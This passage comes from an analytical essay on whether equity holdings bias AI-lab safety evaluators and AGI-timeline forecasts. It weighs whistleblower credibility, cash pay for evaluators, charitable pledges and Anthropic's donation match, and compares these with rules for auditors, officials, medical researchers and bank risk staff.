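A long pause would give outsiders stronger evidence. If OpenAI released a stronger model and began to take Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic still waited, it would be hard to explain the wait as advertising. What a company gives up also matters. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. A company that doesn't sell its best model but uses it to build the next one loses revenue but keeps its position against competitors, whereas one that stopped training would put both at risk.

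Support for regulation could be another test. The Next Web reports that Amodei has suggested an agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Backing the general idea requires little sacrifice. If Anthropic kept backing a specific rule after learning that it would delay Anthropic's next model but not OpenAI's, it would be hard to keep suspecting that the company wants regulation to hold back competitors.

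### When giving up money makes a warning more credible

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his equity had vested, and used that fact to support his warning. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If he had a hypothetical grant of $4 million that vested evenly over four years, waiting two more months would have brought him $500,000. Leaving when he did suggests that he cared more about something else.

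Coxon claimed to be neutral, which is different from speaking against one's interest. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of service, presumably with their stock already vested. They gave up less by leaving than someone who forfeits all their stock. But if they kept the stock, they stood to lose more when people believed their warnings, which counts in favour of their honesty. Coxon wasn't wholly neutral either, because he still held OpenAI equity.

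Other rewards can make up for lost money. A post that spreads as widely as Coxon's may lead to a book, a new job or political influence, and someone who expected these might resign without much conviction. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms is stronger evidence of conviction in this respect, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth and couldn't know that anyone would notice.

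Even a very large sacrifice is evidence only that a person means what they say. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on publicising the date in May when he expected Judgment Day. They were clearly sincere, but the prediction was wrong. In the example with invented numbers, giving up the shares can at best make the biased expert as reliable as the neutral one, which raises the outsider's probability after hearing "near" from 0.39 to 0.63. The probability can't go higher unless the expert also knows more than the neutral one did. It may not reach 0.63 if the shares had already shaped the expert's belief, since the courtroom experiment found that a bias can outlast the role that produced it.

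A witness is also more believable when they concede facts that don't help their case. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would do later. Someone who wanted to damage the company or make his departure more dramatic would have left out that concession.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He replied ten weeks before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Hubinger is not known to have given up any money, but his reply may be better evidence than the resignation, because he was in a position to know whether a plan existed and had a financial reason to say that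 it did.

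## Whether safety staff should hold equity

If AI companies stopped giving shares to the employees whose judgment matters most, outsiders would have less need to discount what those employees tell them. Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed this in 2024 for evaluators, who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. He was concerned more with their safety judgments than with their beliefs about AGI timelines.

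1. AI companies pay evaluators largely in equity.
2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. Evaluators who sound the alarm therefore risk losing a great deal of money.
4. The prospect of such a loss can distort their judgment or keep them quiet.
5. Paying them in cash would remove the problem at an acceptable price.

### Would an alarm really cost evaluators money?

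Hardly anyone disputes that evaluators receive equity. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offered it in their job advertisements.

It is less certain that an alarm lowers the share price. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November 2026, though a verdict that stopped training for two years would probably lower them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can hardly pay for without new models to sell. Scholl's argument is therefore strongest for the most important verdicts, such as those that would stop training for years.

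Some people object that anyone whose judgment could be swayed by owning shares is wrong for the job. A commenter on a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that researchers are still so bad at measuring AI risk that the danger will rarely be obvious, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. The wheat-price experiment supports this reply, since wishful thinking was stronger when the charts were harder to read.

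### An alarm from someone who shares the loss

The most interesting objection to Scholl is that evaluators *should* stand to lose money. An evaluator who says "stop" at a personal cost of $500,000 must mean it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone in their own position than to someone on a special contract, whom they might see as part of a rival group.

A hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, illustrates the tradeoff for the company. In this example, an evaluator paid in cash flags any model that looks doubtful, while one who holds shares lets the borderline cases through.

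| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 90 | 18 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 31% | 60% |

If managers delay a release only when they think a warning is more likely right than wrong, they will ignore every warning from the evaluator paid in cash and act on every warning from the shareholder, which prevents six dangerous releases. If the company has instead promised in advance to hold back any model that an evaluator flags, the evaluator paid in cash stops eight dangerous models and delays 18 safe ones, while the shareholder stops six dangerous models and delays four safe ones.

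Scholl's defenders want the evaluator to estimate the risk and the company to then do what it has already committed to do, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or what they lost by giving the warning. If those things affect the company's response, the defenders think its way of managing risk is broken. The person who raised the objection agreed with this ideal but didn't expect any company to live up to it soon, and still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

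The shareholder's alarm is also more convincing only to people who know that raising it was against the shareholder's financial interest. Colleagues would know this, but the public often wouldn't, because many people believe that warnings of catastrophe are good for AI companies' business. Holding shares might therefore make an evaluator more persuasive inside the company but less persuasive outside it.

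### The price of paying in cash

Equity lets a company pay people without spending cash it may not have. In the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal, one participant estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees would take up to $600 million a year in cash.

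But Scholl proposed this only for evaluators, who are a small part of the staff. At the same rates, 50 evaluators would cost $30 million. Pay has risen since then, and stock-based pay at OpenAI reportedly averaged $1.5 million in 2025. Even at that level, replacing the equity of 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing. Lack of cash is therefore not a fair objection for Anthropic now, though it may have been for a young start-up.

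The company would have to fix the amount of cash in advance, because promising "the cash value of 10,000 shares on the day they would have vested" would give the evaluator the same interest in the share price as owning the shares. But an evaluator paid a fixed sum misses any later rise in the price. Someone who took $1 million in cash in 2022 instead of $1 million in Anthropic options missed a very large gain, and evaluators who watch their colleagues grow rich may want to move to another team.

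Cash would also change who applies. Shares attract optimists, so replacing them with cash of equal market value would make the job less attractive to optimists and more attractive to sceptics. A safety team paid in cash could therefore end up expecting AGI later than its colleagues do, even if holding equity had never changed anyone's timelines.

### Which employees count as evaluators

Companies would need to decide whose pay to change. The engineer who runs a dangerous-capability test is clearly included, but the result may then go to a manager who interprets it, an executive who weighs it against the launch date, and a chief executive who makes the final decision. Replacing only the engineer's equity with cash would keep share ownership from biasing the test, but the people who own the most shares would still decide what to do about the result.

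One participant in the 2024 discussion would have felt much safer if no technical or policy employee had a claim on profits, but thought this might cost too much. Another worried that a strict boundary would make it harder to move in and out of evaluation work. Defenders of the proposal replied that a company should know who is responsible for its safety decisions anyway. Companies in California already have to identify those employees, because SB 53 protects them.

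Changing future pay also doesn't affect the wealth staff already have. Paying Jared Kaplan, the founder who took charge of Anthropic's policy on safe release, a cash salary would not noticeably change his financial exposure to the company.

### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. Scholl asked him why, given that view, he felt comfortable taking equity.

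Carlsmith conceded most of Scholl's case. He agreed that equity could bias safety evaluations, and added that it could do harm even without bias, because the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. Refusing the equity would greatly reduce both problems, though an employee who fears losing their salary can also be reluctant to challenge their employer.

He still decided to accept it, partly because he could give the money away. He thought many people who share his values should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some safety staff, had accepted their equity, though this would depend on how much they gave and to whom. His personal reasons included security, the freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or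 its shares lost value, and to reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

The size of such a conflict can change quickly. Private investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion two months before Carlsmith wrote, and it was worth about eight times as much when it listed. Someone who thinks a $1 million conflict is acceptable may have a conflict of several million dollars a year later, and find the shares much harder to give up.

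Carlsmith did most of his thinking about AI risk in public before he joined, so anyone can compare what he writes now with what he wrote then. Few employees can offer this safeguard. It is imperfect because he already owned shares in listed companies that benefit from AI, and because inside information could also change his views.

He also distinguished Scholl's proposal from two similar-sounding alternatives. A company could pay safety staff less than other researchers, or it could leave pay unchanged while the safety community pressed those staff to refuse their equity. Either would make safety work less attractive to good researchers who care about both safety and money, and some of them would build more capable models instead.

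### The employee who notices no effect

Another Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that holding equity did not affect their decisions much. They could not remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They also said that they had found it easy to pledge half of their shares to charity, and that they put much less effort into reducing their taxes than someone driven by money would.

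A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it doesn't affect them. The lawsuit experiments support this. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, and said they were biased in many other ways, such as by having a stable, high-status job.

The point about taxes is better evidence than the introspection because it concerns behaviour. But a person can be careless about tax and still find it painful to conclude that the company they work for and own shares in should stop. It would help to know how often shareholders and non-shareholders on the same team recommended delay when they saw the same test results, but no company has published a record of this.

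### Selling, refusing and disclosing

Beth Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to minimise any real or apparent conflict with her work at METR. She says in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she would have sold sooner, but chances to sell were rare, and OpenAI did not allow her to donate the units or give them to another employee. So in September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their value. If she had held $1 million of units, a 10% rise would have been worth $100,000 to her before the pledge, $20,000 after it, and nothing after the sale.

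Employees who sell their equity no longer have a stake in its price, but they may keep the belief, as participants in the courtroom experiment did after their role ended. Current employees also have unvested equity, which they can't sell. Refusing equity from the start avoids both problems, but the employee then bears the cost instead of the company. By the 2024 estimate, they would give up about two-thirds of their pay.

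Having no shares doesn't guarantee caution. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he has been one of the most confident public predictors of early AGI. He did have a large investment in Helion, a fusion power company that would benefit if AI needed more electricity. A chief executive without shares also still has status, power and a reputation that depend on the company.

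Staff who disclose their equity still hold it, and they rely on readers to allow for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he moved to a think tank in 2024 to work on AI risk, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied, in the comments on his post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, that his wife had no plans to sell all her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important votes, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if she sold them, because he would still be married to the company's president.

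Karnofsky told readers to judge his arguments on their merits and weigh the conflict of interest for themselves. He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. Readers need this kind of disclosure to know which of his views would make or lose him money.

But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers with a financial incentive to exaggerate did so more when the people they advised knew about the incentive, and those people did not discount the advice enough.

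### Pledges and Anthropic's donation match

Carlsmith's main argument for keeping the equity was that he could give it away, and Anthropic encourages its staff to do so. According to employees and others who have followed the scheme, the company gave three shares for each one early employees pledged to charity, on up to half of their equity. For people who joined later, reportedly from 2025, it offered one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff take part. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, they had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion from the company.

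The table shows what the match does for an employee who starts with $10 million of shares and pledges the maximum.

| | No pledge | Early employee, 3:1 | Later employee, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee keeps | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Shares for charity, with match | $0 | $20 million | $5 million |
| Personal gain if the price rises 10% | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.75 million |
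| Charity's gain if the price rises 10% | $0 | $2 million | $0.5 million |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal gain but raises the total amount that depends on the rise from $1 million to $2.5 million. If the employee values a dollar for their chosen charity at more than 25 cents in their own pocket, the pledge makes them care more about the share price. For the later employee, the break-even point is 50 cents. People who pledge half their wealth presumably care a great deal about the charities. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the match in shares, so its value keeps rising and falling with the share price.

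A charitable interest may bias an evaluator just as much as a selfish one, even though many people would call it nobler. An evaluator might find it easier to admit "I want this model released because it will make me rich" than "I want it released because the money will save thousands of children from malaria". The second wish is harder to recognise as a bias because it seems like a good reason to release the model, and some would say it is one, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

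People can have this interest without owning shares. The employee who noticed no effect argued that their own equity added almost nothing to their charitable reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues with similar values held vastly more. On that view, paying one altruistic evaluator in cash would remove only a small part of their interest in the share price.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund strengthens the effect. The company gave the fund 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, and Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value, reportedly measured from the offer price of $83. At that price the fund's shares are worth $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would have about $148 billion for charity, more than twice as much.

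Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's prospectus, as quoted by Canelakes, calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. Until the founders hand over the shares, they could keep the whole gain from any rise in the share price. Even if they carry out the pledge in full, a 10% rise would add about $400 million to each founder's remaining wealth. Someone with $4 billion can hardly spend the extra money, though, so the pledged billions and control of the company may matter more to the founders than their private fortunes.

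People who give shares away can sometimes keep the votes. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Donors can go further than a pledge by giving up their personal stake. Pollard reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But the money available for good causes may still depend on the share price, and Coefficient Giving funds AI safety researchers, among others.

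### Equity that pays only if AI goes well

Another suggestion in the 2024 discussion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits. This equity would give an evaluator no reason to approve a model that made money at everyone else's expense.

Windfall equity would help less than it seems to in the worst cases, because ordinary shares would also be worthless after a catastrophe. In the earlier release example, suppose windfall units rose as much as the shares if all went well and became worthless in a disaster. Their holder would have the same reason as a shareholder to favour the release. Windfall equity makes a difference when a release harms outsiders, for instance by putting millions of people out of work, but leaves the company profitable.

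A windfall unit can also increase its holder's stake in early AGI. In the invented company, a unit that paid $340 if AGI arrived by the end of 2029 and went well, and nothing otherwise, would be worth $102 if AGI were certain to go well, the same as a share. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from later to early AGI would add $34 to the unit's value but only $11 to a share's. A unit with no deadline would avoid this, though its holder might wait decades for the money. Someone other than the company would also have to decide whether AGI had gone well.

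One participant proposed paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude good people without savings, and evaluators who borrowed money in the meantime would give their lenders influence over them.

### Rules for auditors, officials and medical researchers

US securities rules bar an accounting firm from auditing a company if anyone on the audit team, or their spouse or dependants, owns even one of its shares. The lead partner must also step down from the audit after five years. The share ban stops auditors from profiting when the share price rises, but they still have a reason to please the company because it pays them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. An AI evaluator paid in cash would have a similar reason to please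 the company, and would depend even more on a single client.

US federal officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that directly affects their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings of listed shares and for diversified funds. They can avoid the conflict by stepping aside from the matter or selling the asset. When the government tells them to sell, they can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Evaluators at an AI company can't postpone the tax this way, so those with cheap early options would face a large tax bill if they sold everything.

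Medicine relies more on disclosure. Researchers with federal health funding must tell their university about relevant holdings worth more than $5,000 in a listed company, and the university decides what to do about them. A drug company applying for approval must report outside investigators' larger holdings, but it only has to identify the investigators it employs. Many big trials also have a monitoring committee that sees early results and can recommend stopping, and official guidance advises against appointing anyone with a financial stake in the outcome. The scientists who know the drug best can keep their shares because people without shares advise on whether to continue the trial.

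Banks offer the closest comparison, because their risk staff are employees too. After the 2008 crisis, an international group of financial regulators recommended that banks pay risk staff independently of the businesses they oversee. The recommendation targets bonuses tied to a particular trading desk, and risk staff can still own shares in the bank. But if an AI company sells little besides its main models, owning its shares is almost the same as being paid from the business that safety staff oversee.

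### Who restricts shareholdings in AI

No frontier AI company is known to stop its safety staff from holding its shares. Anthropic expects the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have no financial stake in the company, but the trustees don't test models. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them.

Government evaluators face stricter rules. The US criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers federal employees who test AI models. British civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute, may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their own investments. Former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton noted that some other jobs in AI policy and evaluation require people to give up or donate their shares in AI companies.

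Private auditors are about to become more important. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The ban on auditors' shareholdings applies to audits of financial statements, so it won't automatically cover people who audit AI safety.

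Some of the firms that hope to do this auditing want rules for it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict requirements, but the question may still be a good one.

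Anthropic's listing makes it practical to require evaluators to sell their shares, because they no longer have to wait for a tender offer. The lock-up on most employees' shares could still last until mid-May 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. An evaluator with $5 million of vested shares who sold the permitted 10% on the first day would still lose $450,000 if a bad verdict lowered the price by 10%. Selling a further 35% at the second opportunity would reduce that loss to $275,000.

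The listing also weakens Karnofsky's point about votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders now jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no claim on profits. So it seems a founder could sell ordinary stock without the group losing control.

The listing creates conflicts of interest outside the company. Journalists, academics and independent evaluators can now buy Anthropic shares through an ordinary broker, and nobody will know unless they have to disclose it.

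### What each remedy would do to verdicts and timelines

The financial stakes in a safety verdict differ from those in an AGI timeline. A verdict on Anthropic's next model mostly affects Anthropic's shares, while news that AGI is near can raise the share price of every company that benefits from AI. Scholl recognised this when he told Carlsmith that people who influence risk assessment would ideally sell their other AI shares too, though he admitted that AI is hard to separate from the rest of the market.

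The table shows what an evaluator with $5 million of vested Anthropic shares would lose if their own verdict lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, and what they would gain if news of early AGI raised all AI shares by 10%. The AI fund in the example has 5% of its money in Anthropic.

| Remedy | Loss from a bad verdict | Gain from news of early AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and keep the shares | $500,000 | $500,000 |
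| Pledge half, with a 3:1 match | $250,000, plus $1 million for charity | $250,000, plus $1 million for charity |
| Sell and buy a fund of AI companies | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Sell and buy government bonds | $0 | $0 |
| Keep the shares but leave the decision to others | $500,000, but from someone else's verdict | $500,000 |

If evaluators move their money from company equity into an AI fund, they lose 95% of their financial stake in the verdict but keep all of their stake in AGI arriving early. Having someone without shares make the decision also protects the verdict, but it doesn't stop money from influencing evaluators' timelines. To prevent that, evaluators would have to hold assets that don't depend much on AI, which now rules out even a fund that tracks the whole stock market.

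Scholl's proposal would also probably reduce bias in evaluators' verdicts more than in their timelines. If a company with 5,000 employees paid 100 evaluators in cash, they would still hear about AGI every day from 4,900 colleagues who own shares. If beliefs spread between colleagues, as in Bénabou's model of groupthink, the evaluators could pick up a bias from them even though their own pay no longer encourages it. Paying all staff in cash would reduce this influence, but it would only replace future grants, and nobody has proposed that Anthropic's staff hand back the options and stock units they already hold.
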